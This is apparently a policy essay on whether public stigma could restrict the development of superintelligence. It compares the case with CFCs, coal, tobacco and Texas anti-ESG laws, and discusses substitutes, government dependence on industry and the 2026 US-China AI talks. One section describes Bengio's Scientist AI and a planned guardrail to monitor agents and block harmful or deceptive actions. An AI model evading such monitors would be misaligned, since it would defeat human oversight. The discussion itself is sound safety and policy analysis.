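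Oil companies survived the end of leaded petrol easily because lead was only an additive. Asbestos was Johns-Manville's main business, and it fought much harder and lost much more. Frontier AI developers would probably fight a ban on superintelligence as hard as Johns-Manville fought its lawsuits, because much of their value depends on models they have not built yet.

Both campaigns also targeted something a chemist could identify and measure, such as the lead in a litre of petrol, whereas nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence.

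### Superintelligence as the target

The Statement on Superintelligence applies the same approach to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wrote and circulated it in October 2025. It calls for halting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, lists signatories as different as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American military officer. If high-status accusers help a stigma spread, as Devers and colleagues expect, these signatories should help the campaign.

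The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, said there is "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence in order to get the most from AI. Someone who accepts this can use a chatbot every day and still think, without hypocrisy, that OpenAI is doing something disgraceful.

The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while only 5 percent supported unregulated development of advanced AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but this is an overstatement because the 95 percent includes people who were unsure or only wanted more regulation. Some independent support comes from the Opinium poll for LBC, where 37 percent of Britons wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and 18 percent wanted to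 stop it altogether. The combined 55 percent is larger than the 42 percent who would abolish generative AI, although the questions in the two polls differed.

Companies could also escape a stigma on pursuing superintelligence without leaving the AI business, an option tobacco companies never had. If one renounced superintelligence and kept selling AI, campaigners could praise it and press its competitors to follow.

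No AI company develops superintelligence separately from its ordinary products. The same researchers use the same chips to build a model that is both a better product and a step towards more powerful systems. Existing models also help engineers write the code for their successors. A company can therefore describe every new model as an improved assistant, and critics will struggle to show that it is anything else. If they condemn the whole company, they are again condemning its useful products.

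Defenders of the narrower strategy can reply that a rule only needs to separate new training runs from old models, not one company or computer from another. A training run has a beginning and requires an amount of computing that regulators can estimate. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A government could forbid runs above some limit and let companies keep selling models they had already finished. Nuclear power followed this pattern in the United States, where utilities stopped ordering reactors but kept running those they had, which still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

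This reply is sound for existing products, but a limit on training would not stop all progress. Developers could still make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer. Users would welcome those gains, but people worried about superintelligence would want to restrict some of them too, and it would again be hard to separate old products from new dangers.

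The narrower strategy also shifts the usefulness objection from existing benefits to promised ones. A limit on new training runs would take nothing away from a person who uses ChatGPT to write letters, and people usually mind losing what they have more than missing out on what they were promised. But AI companies promise large benefits. They will say that the forbidden model might have cured cancer, and campaigners will need to show that patients could get the cure some other way.

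## Cheap substitutes as a condition for stigma

With most products, people want the service, such as cold food from a refrigerator, and do not care what provides it. A patient who wants a cure, for example, does not care which machine found it. This suggests that condemnation of a product leads to restriction only if its users can get the same service elsewhere at a cost they will tolerate.

In its strong form, the rule is that stigma cannot restrict a product that has no substitute. A weaker form is that a substitute makes restriction easier. In a rival account, stigma or the threat of a law comes first and makes the old product a bad investment, and companies then develop substitutes because they expect to sell them. If the strong form is true, opponents of frontier AI need to find an alternative before they can win limits on training, whereas under the rival account the alternative may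 appear only after the limits do.

### Spray cans and refrigerators

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals once used to propel sprays, cool refrigerators and clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The public quickly turned against spray cans, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the largest producer, at risk. The United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978. The ban cost very little because a pump did the same job (Dugoua, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, 2021).

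CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the other uses of CFCs in 1980, and industry blocked them. DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped paying for the research in the early 1980s. Customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while the old one was legal. The same accusation against the same chemicals therefore led to a ban only where a substitute was cheap, which is good evidence for the strong form.

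Later events in the CFC case fit less well with the idea that stigma requires cheap substitutes. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont supported international limits in 1986. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. People still disagree about whether the substitutes were ready by then. Dialogue Earth argues that technology made the agreement politically possible, since DuPont had identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

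Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes and comparing them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 percent with a different statistical method. The rise was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989, which suggests that companies were not holding finished inventions ready to patent as soon as governments signed. The increase was about as large for substitutes that never went into consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers probably did not cause it.

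The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "substitute" can mean a molecule known to chemists or a product that factories can buy. In 1987 the refrigerator industry mostly had the first kind. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted in Pielke (2012), wrote that without regulation there could be no substitutes, but "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". The strong form of the claim fits the ozone case only if a believable promise of substitutes is enough. Governments also began with a modest target. Dugoua (2023) adds in a revised version of *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that companies could make large early cuts just by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, when research on the replacements was well under way.

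The case also shows that buyers can tolerate a substitute that isn't cheap. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the old ones. But if a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of refrigerant, a tenfold increase in the refrigerant's price adds $18 to the cost of the refrigerator, less than 4 percent. Buyers would hardly notice, and DuPont could expect better profits than it was making on CFCs.

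### Coal, gas and solar power

Coal had two substitutes, natural gas and renewable power. In the United States, the average price of natural gas fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to about $2.50 in 2016, while coal's share of electricity fell from almost half to less than a third. Solar and wind power became cheap a little later. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new plants at $44 per megawatt-hour for solar, $33 for onshore wind and $78 for offshore wind. Solar had cost roughly ten times as much in 2010. According to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), more than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that started up in 2025 produced power for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

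These figures divide the lifetime cost of a plant by all the electricity it will produce. They leave out most of the cost of supplying power on a windless night. They also compare new plants only with other new plants, and an old, already paid-for coal plant may still be cheaper to run. Solar power is therefore a much better substitute for a new coal plant than for an existing one.

Coal supports the weaker form of the rule but can't really test the strong form, because stigma, regulation and cheap alternatives all arrived within about a decade. Even where solar is cheap, governments that depend on coal have been slow to give it up. There is also some evidence that policy can come first and make the substitute cheap. A German law of 2000 paid owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of ordinary electricity, and helped create the mass market that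 brought the price of solar down. But that law subsidized solar rather than restricting coal.

France has written the strong form of this condition into law. Since 2023 it has banned domestic flights where a train can make the trip in less than two and a half hours. The ban affected three routes, which suggests how little a government can restrict if it requires a close substitute first.

### Cigarettes before vaping

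Smokers had no close substitute for cigarettes when California began its anti-smoking advertisements in 1990. Nicotine gum and patches existed but were a poor replacement, and e-cigarettes reached the United States and Europe only in the mid-2000s. In a British trial published in 2019, 18 percent of smokers who received e-cigarettes had stayed off cigarettes a year later, compared with 10 percent of those who received gum, patches or similar products. Governments nevertheless taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted their advertising and banned smoking in offices and bars, which shows that governments can restrict a product that has no close substitute.

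Its defenders can reply that none of these rules took cigarettes away, since smokers could still smoke outside the bar. Bans on sale have been rare. Bhutan banned tobacco sales in 2004, could not stop smuggling, and lifted the ban during the Covid pandemic. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have barred shops from selling cigarettes to anyone born after 2008, but a new government repealed it before the ban took effect, even though vapes were already widely sold. A narrower rule fits these cases and the refrigerators better: the closer a restriction comes to removing a product, the more it needs a substitute. Most of the people whom the "truth" campaign kept from smoking had never started, so they needed no substitute.

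Substitutes can attract stigma of their own. India banned e-cigarettes in 2019 but left ordinary cigarettes on sale. HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs that does not deplete the ozone layer, is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on it and other HFCs. The stigmatized industry may also have a stake in the substitute. Altria paid $12.8 billion for a third of the vaping company Juul in 2018, and DuPont sold the replacements for its own CFCs.

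### Keeping the models that exist

A limit on training more powerful AI models would be close to a ban on the next model. Nothing can replace greater ability itself, so campaigners looking for substitutes have to consider what people would use that ability for.

Existing models cover most everyday uses. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard studied about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that practical advice, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of them. A person who wants help with a letter gains little from a model that can also do original mathematics. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. The complaints probably reflected attachment to GPT-4o's manner more than its usefulness. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still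 chose GPT-4o on a given day. Most people use whichever model the app gives them, so neither the complaints nor the 0.1 percent figure shows how much they would miss a newer model.

Models with older levels of capability are also getting cheaper to use, as solar panels did. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of the fall came from training smaller, more efficient models, which a limit on only the largest training runs would still allow.

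Existing models do not provide the benefits that companies promise from later ones, such as solving scientific problems that current models cannot or doing weeks of work without supervision. They might be a poor defence against a hacker with a newer model. Their knowledge also goes out of date, although they can look up recent facts on the web.

A freeze would keep the best model of whichever company was ahead when it began in the lead, and save that company the cost of training another. Maxwell and Briscoe think environmentalists succeeded against CFCs partly because DuPont stood to gain from the rules, and they recommend looking for such allies. But an AI company has a weaker motive than DuPont had, because investors value it for growth that a freeze would largely prevent.

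### Systems built for one task

Narrow AI systems can fulfil some of the most valuable promises made for frontier AI, including part of the promise to cure cancer. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has become a standard tool in biology without having general abilities such as writing. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, whose final results appeared in January 2026, radiologists who used an AI system to read mammograms missed no more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists, with 44 percent less reading. In February 2025, the European weather centre began running a machine-learning forecasting model that beats the older physics-based model on many measures.

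Narrow systems do not cover work that moves between different kinds of tasks, such as running an office or taking a software project from a vague request to a finished product. They may also fall behind general models in areas where they once led. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems built for mathematics. A year later it reached gold with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. If general models keep overtaking specialized ones, users who choose a specialized one will give up more performance.

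Narrow AI systems can be dangerous too. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that protein-design software could redesign known toxins so that the screening programs used by DNA suppliers missed some of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists narrowness as one of several ways to reduce the danger from an AI system, alongside limits on what it can do and how far ahead it can plan.

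### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge but no goals. It would only judge what is true, whereas an AI agent chooses actions to bring something about. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is correct. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

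The training differs from a chatbot's in two main ways. First, developers would label almost everything people have written as a claim somebody made, and reserve a separate form for measurements, proofs and the results of computations. The Predictor should then learn to explain why people say things without learning to talk as they do. Second, developers would never reward it for what happens after it answers, so it would have no reason to distort a forecast to change events. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm, and it would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

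Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that this would be safe:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is small because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. The argument depends on those two assumptions. The paper also sets out requirements for labelling the data but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

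A working Scientist AI would forecast, generate hypotheses and design experiments, so it could replace a frontier model in much scientific work. It would not provide most of what AI companies now want to sell. LawZero calls the Predictor "very much not an assistant model", and an employer who wants software to do a clerk's job needs something that acts. Somebody could build an agent that asks the Predictor which action would work best and then takes it, but the safety argument does not cover such agents, or people who misuse the Predictor's honest answers.

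LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A guardrail supplements an AI agent rather than replacing it, so a working one would make frontier models easier to justify. Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, and that this would take training on the scale of today's frontier models, as TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. Scientist AI would therefore be expensive, and a simple cap on the size of training runs would forbid it too. Scientist AI is also meant to help researchers build superintelligent systems more safely, which some opponents of superintelligence would dislike.

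Research on refrigerants took off only after governments had committed to limits, and supporters of Scientist AI could hope that a limit on agents would spur research on it in the same way. This is possible, but chemists in 1987 knew which family of molecules to try, whereas nobody yet knows whether a system without goals can match an agent at difficult research.

### Buyers who want to be ahead

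None of these alternatives would satisfy a buyer who mainly wants a better model than his competitor has. A refrigerator keeps food cold no matter what the neighbours own, but a trading firm makes money by being faster or better informed than other traders. For such a buyer, last year's model is a substitute only if his rivals are also using it.

Suppose two rival law firms can each buy a better model for 2. A firm that has it alone gains 10 in business, and the other loses 10. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy, neither gains any business, and each is 2 worse off than before. If a law stopped both of them, the old model would serve them just as well. (The example leaves out their clients, who might get better advice.)

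This objection is sound but applies to only part of the demand. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not competing with anyone, and a hospital mostly wants to treat its patients. Where buyers do compete, a national law can often bind both sides, as it would with two law firms in Chicago.

The problem is harder across borders, and it arose even with CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban on CFC sprays, while European companies kept selling. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because American officials assured it that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Armies care about relative strength more than any chemical company does. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries agreed to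 limit their battleships, and each could keep an older fleet because the others had accepted limits too. The agreement lasted until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s.

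## Government dependence on an industry's revenue and strategic value

Parts of a government other than the army may also want a disliked industry to prosper. A finance ministry that relies on the industry's taxes, or on dividends from state-owned shares, would have to find the money elsewhere if the industry shrank. Jobs and growth matter most to legislators from places where the industry is concentrated and to leaders who face elections. Strategic value, meaning what an industry adds to a country's military power or its independence from rivals, matters to generals and intelligence agencies, who may not care what the public thinks of their suppliers.

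### Tobacco money in China and Japan

The US government takes in less than $10 billion a year from tobacco taxes, about 0.2 percent of its revenue, so it would lose little if people quit. China's government depends far more on tobacco. The country's tobacco industry produced a record 1.65 trillion yuan (about $244 billion) in profits and taxes in 2025 (Ma, *China has the world's largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?*). NDTV, citing the New York Times, puts this at roughly 7 percent of government revenue, nearly as much as China says it spends on defence.

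China's tobacco regulator also runs China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes 40 to 50 percent of the world's cigarettes. Around 2017 it blocked a national ban on indoor smoking. In August 2020 the corporation's head visited the leaders of Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people that was about to pass its own ban. The law it adopted a month later contained an exemption (The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*). Between 2003 and 2023, cigarette consumption rose 39 percent in China and fell 26.4 percent in the rest of the world. Rising incomes probably explain part of the increase, but the government has also left cigarettes cheap, at about $3 a pack.

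The Chinese government could reduce cigarette sales by raising taxes. In the month after a tax rise in May 2015, wholesale cigarette sales were 15.9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China urged to raise tobacco taxes as health costs outpace industry revenue* (2026). Some of that drop may have come from shops stocking up before the rise. The government has not raised the tax since. Ma describes a study by a Beijing university that found the industry does the economy more harm than good. Even if the study is right, it may not persuade a finance ministry, because most of the lung cancers come decades after the tax is collected.

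Japan's government must by law own at least a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance minister approves the company's directors and the retail price of cigarettes (Japan Tobacco's *Regulations and Key Laws* (2026)). The minister held 666,885,200 shares at the end of 2025, almost exactly the legal minimum. At that year's dividend of 234 yen a share, the stake earned the state about 156 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. When Japan restricted indoor smoking in 2018, it exempted existing small restaurants and bars, which are more than half of the country's total. The Global Tobacco Index, the campaigners' ranking of industry interference, attributes the weakening of the law to the industry.

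Japan's government depends on tobacco revenue, but smoking is still declining there and the government is still raising tobacco taxes. Bloomberg's *Japan Squeezes Dwindling Ranks of Smokers to Fund Defense Plans* (2026) reports that increases through 2029 should bring in about 212 billion yen a year for the military. Higher taxes should persuade more people to quit, but they also make defence funding partly dependent on people who keep smoking.

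### Bonds backed by cigarette sales

The American states that sued the cigarette companies came to depend on them afterwards. Under the 1998 settlement, the companies pay the states every April, and the amount depends mainly on how many cigarettes they shipped the year before. Many states and counties sold bonds backed by these future payments to get the money at once. In simplified form:

payment ≈ last year's payment × (1 − fall in shipments) × (1 + inflation adjustment)

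The inflation adjustment is at least 3 percent a year. If shipments fell by 2 percent a year, payments would grow by about 1 percent a year and be about 20 percent higher after 20 years. But cigarette sales have fallen by an average of 5.4 percent a year since 2009, according to an Invesco analysis cited by Octus. At that rate, payments would shrink by about 2.6 percent a year and be about 40 percent lower after 20 years.

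Some borrowers did not allow for such a steep decline. In 2026 the body that Nassau County, New York, set up to sell its tobacco bonds missed a payment. It owed investors $35.9 million on June 1 but had received only $14.7 million from the cigarette companies in April, according to Tobacco Reporter.

A state that sold its tobacco settlement payments to bond investors passed much of the risk to them, so it may care less about next year's cigarette sales than a state that kept its payments. By 2014, investors were receiving at least a third of the settlement money, according to a ProPublica analysis in The Bond Buyer's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States with Billions in Toxic Debt*. Craig Johnson, a public finance scholar, and two colleagues found that states that issued tobacco bonds spent less on preventing smoking. But a state that is short of cash has reason both to borrow and to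 cut spending, so the bonds may not have caused the lower spending.

A 2003 court case is better evidence of dependence. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to provide a $12 billion guarantee before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 states, most of which had sued the company a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the guarantee, and the judge did.

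### Which governments promised to give up coal

Coal offers a test of how much dependence matters, because some governments have promised to stop using it and others have not. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) studied the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to close their coal power plants and build no new ones unless the plants capture their carbon. The alliance began in 2017, and by the time of the study it had 30 national and 22 regional members. Together they had only 4.4 percent of the world's coal power capacity, and 24 of them had no coal plants. Jewell and colleagues estimated that the promises would prevent 1.6 gigatons of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and that the world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their lifetimes.

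The researchers then compared 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, including 14 members. They measured dependence mainly by coal's share of electricity and by how much coal a country mined per person. They measured a state's capacity to bear the costs by income per person and by a score from the democracy group Freedom House, which rates how transparent a government is and how free it is from corruption and undue influence. Countries that depended more on coal were less likely to join, while richer and better-governed countries were more likely to. Coal's share of electricity and the government score together predicted membership about as well as the longer list of 11 variables.

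The statistical model was based on only fourteen members. Still, it gave five big coal users at least a 5 percent chance of joining, and three of them (Spain, Germany and the United States) have since joined. South Korea, which was not among the five, joined in November 2025, when it got about 30 percent of its electricity from coal, as S&P Global reported. Morocco joined in 2023 with a coal share of over 60 percent and later promised to stop using coal by 2040 if it receives enough foreign aid. Heavy dependence on coal evidently makes such a promise less likely but doesn't rule it out.

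Overcoming a government's dependence on an industry's jobs can be expensive. In Germany, a government commission proposed €40 billion in aid for coal regions, on top of compensation for companies and workers, in return for a coal exit that could take until 2038.

A promise also binds later governments only weakly. *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) still lists the United States as a member of the alliance. But according to the campaign group Global Energy Monitor (2026), 59 percent of the American coal units due to close in 2025 stayed open, many because the government ordered it.

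Jewell and colleagues conclude that an "affordable 'entrance fee'" may matter more to governments than the benefits of membership. If the same is true of AI, countries without a frontier developer will be the first to support a limit on training, but their support will have the least effect.

### AI in growth and public budgets

Governments have so far received little direct income from frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly lost money, and companies that lose money pay little tax on profits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Many American states have given up revenue by exempting data centers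 from sales tax. The main exceptions are local governments such as Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers and has recently received nearly half of its property tax revenue from them.

AI matters much more to growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. This figure exaggerates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary office computers and software, and the United States imports much of the equipment. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other investment. But even if AI's share of growth were much smaller, a president would worry about losing it before an election.

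The stock market is another worry, because many Americans' pensions depend partly on the few technology companies that make up much of the S&P 500. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households about $20 trillion. Even politicians who think AI stocks are overpriced therefore have a reason to avoid frightening investors.

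Politicians have less reason to protect AI for its jobs than they had to protect coal. A finished data center may employ only a hundred or so people, and the leading developers employ thousands, mostly in a few rich cities. No region would collapse if these developers stopped training new models, although construction workers would lose a lot of work. Legislators from mining districts had to defend coal, but many voters expect AI to take jobs, so a legislator whose voters fear for their office jobs could gain by attacking it.

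### Military contracts and Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together the contracts amount to less than a thousandth of one year's defence budget. Officials consider AI strategically valuable mostly because of what they expect from later models and because they fear that China will get those models first. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

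Trump has argued against slowing AI development on strategic grounds. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to be careful" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

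The administration has also punished a developer for refusing some military uses. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. His department threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

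Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The government said that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. That is a reasonable position for a customer, but it does not explain why the government needed to do more than end the contract.

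The dispute suggests that strategic value protects the development of AI better than it protects any particular developer. The Defense Department could treat Anthropic as expendable because OpenAI was ready to replace it. The dispute also gives other companies a reason not to refuse the department. In 2018 Google let a contract to analyse drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested, and the government did not retaliate as it did against Anthropic.

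### Governments that fear losing control

Strategic value can also lead a government to restrict an industry. After the Second World War, the United States valued nuclear technology so highly that it would not let private companies own reactors until 1954. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and to cap the number of their long-range missiles. Both governments still thought nuclear weapons were useful, but they feared how the other side might use them and the harm an accident might cause.

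In a smaller example from AI policy, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Such limits reduce Nvidia's sales, which the government accepts for the sake of security. A government that came to see advanced AI as a threat to its own control might be willing to make AI developers lose money too. Some politicians already favor restrictions that would do so, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

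However, a government can control an industry without restraining it. China controls its tobacco industry completely, and the industry sells more cigarettes than it did 20 years ago. A government that took over frontier AI because it feared a rival would probably train larger models faster and in greater secrecy, and campaigners would have no shareholders, customers or competitors to pressure. Fear of a rival therefore makes a government less willing to accept limits unless the rival accepts them too. Both governments would have a reason to agree on limits if they feared an accident or AI that nobody can control.

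### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 are an early test of which fear is stronger. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House in September, and that Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders did agree on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

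Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said, more narrowly, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, which would leave smaller attacks to machines. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of November 28, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is only partly new, since Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

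The two governments have announced no limits on how powerful a model anyone may train. Sharing test methods and keeping a person in the chain of command required neither side to give up much, as one would expect from Jewell and colleagues' work on coal. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Governments sometimes make agreements that require small concessions before they make ones that require large concessions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. But that crisis had frightened both governments badly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Trump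 and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If they promised to delay a model, or to let the other country's inspectors into a data center, both governments would have to give something up. That would be much stronger evidence than a small concession that they fear losing control of AI more than falling behind.

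## Anti-ESG laws and other industry counter-campaigns

Texas collected more than $9 billion in taxes on oil and gas production in fiscal 2023. A year later, the state's comptroller cited that revenue in defending laws against banks and funds that avoid the industry, according to Bond Case Briefs (2024). A government that depends on an industry can punish those who avoid it, as well as refuse to restrict it.

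The Texas laws targeted ESG investing, in which investors weigh environmental, social and governance factors, such as a company's emissions or the independence of its board, along with its profits. Some ESG funds avoid oil shares on moral grounds, as a divesting university does, and others because they expect climate laws to make oil less profitable. Opponents tend to call both practices boycotts.

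### Texas's blacklist

Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down Texas Anti-ESG Investment Law* explains how Texas Senate Bill 13, passed in 2021, uses the state's power as an investor and a customer. State pension funds must sell their holdings in any financial company that "boycotts energy companies". A business with ten or more employees must promise not to boycott energy companies before it can get a state contract worth more than $100,000. The comptroller keeps a list of boycotters and presumes that a company is one if it ignores his questions for 60 days. A second law, SB 19, bars public bodies from hiring banks that restrict their business with the firearms industry.

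The first list, in August 2022, named ten companies, including the asset manager BlackRock and the Swiss bank UBS. *Texas threatens divestments from alleged energy-boycotting banks* (Axios, 2022) reports that the comptroller's staff considered whether a company had publicly pledged to meet environmental standards stricter than the law required. By early 2026 the list contained more than a dozen companies and about 332 funds, according to *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice* (Wilson, 2026). State pension systems had by then sold billions of dollars of holdings. Companies also lost contracts. The Texas Observer reported that the small town of Anna declined to give Citigroup a $100 million bond deal.

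On February 4, 2026, a federal judge struck down SB 13. He found that its ban on "any action" meant to penalize fossil-fuel companies covered protected speech, such as arguing in public against reliance on oil, and was too vague for anyone to tell what else it covered. He also noted the comptroller's statement that companies could get off the list just by quitting sustainable-investing associations, so Texas evidently cared about their public stance at least as much as their lending.

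Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) reports that in late May a three-judge appeals panel, including two Democratic appointees, let Texas resume enforcing the law during the appeal. Wilson expected a full ruling in 2027. The law firm Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests Texas could win if the appeals court thinks the judge gave too little weight to the law's use against plain refusals to do business, which are not speech.

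### The cost to Texas towns and schools

Towns and school districts borrow by issuing bonds, which a bank called an underwriter buys and resells to investors. Five of the largest underwriters (JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Fidelity) left the Texas market when the two laws took effect in September 2021. They had handled about 35 percent of the state's municipal debt.

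Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, measured what their departure cost. Borrowers tend to use the same underwriter for years, so the researchers calculated how much of each borrower's debt the five banks had handled between 2007 and 2016. For the school district of Pflugerville, near Austin, the share was 70 percent. For Mesquite, near Dallas, it was zero. They then compared what happened to borrowing costs at each kind of place:

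effect = change in interest rate for reliant borrowers − change for other borrowers

A nationwide rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison. The researchers also compared Texas with other states, in case something else in 2021 had affected the kind of borrower that uses big banks.

Borrowers that had raised most of their money through the five banks paid up to 0.41 percentage points more in interest, or $410,000 a year on a $100 million bond. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers paid an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they raised in the first eight months. When borrowers auctioned their bonds, fewer banks bid and the winning rate was higher. Like the coal companies Green and Vallee studied, Texas schools could not easily replace the banks that left them, though in Texas the banks left because of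 anti-ESG laws.

The estimate covers both laws, and Garrett and Ivanov thought SB 19 in particular was aimed at the four biggest banks, which all had policies on guns. The cost of protecting oil alone may therefore be much smaller. The banks also partly returned. In a later summary for the investor network PRI, Garrett and Ivanov say the long-run effects are hard to establish.

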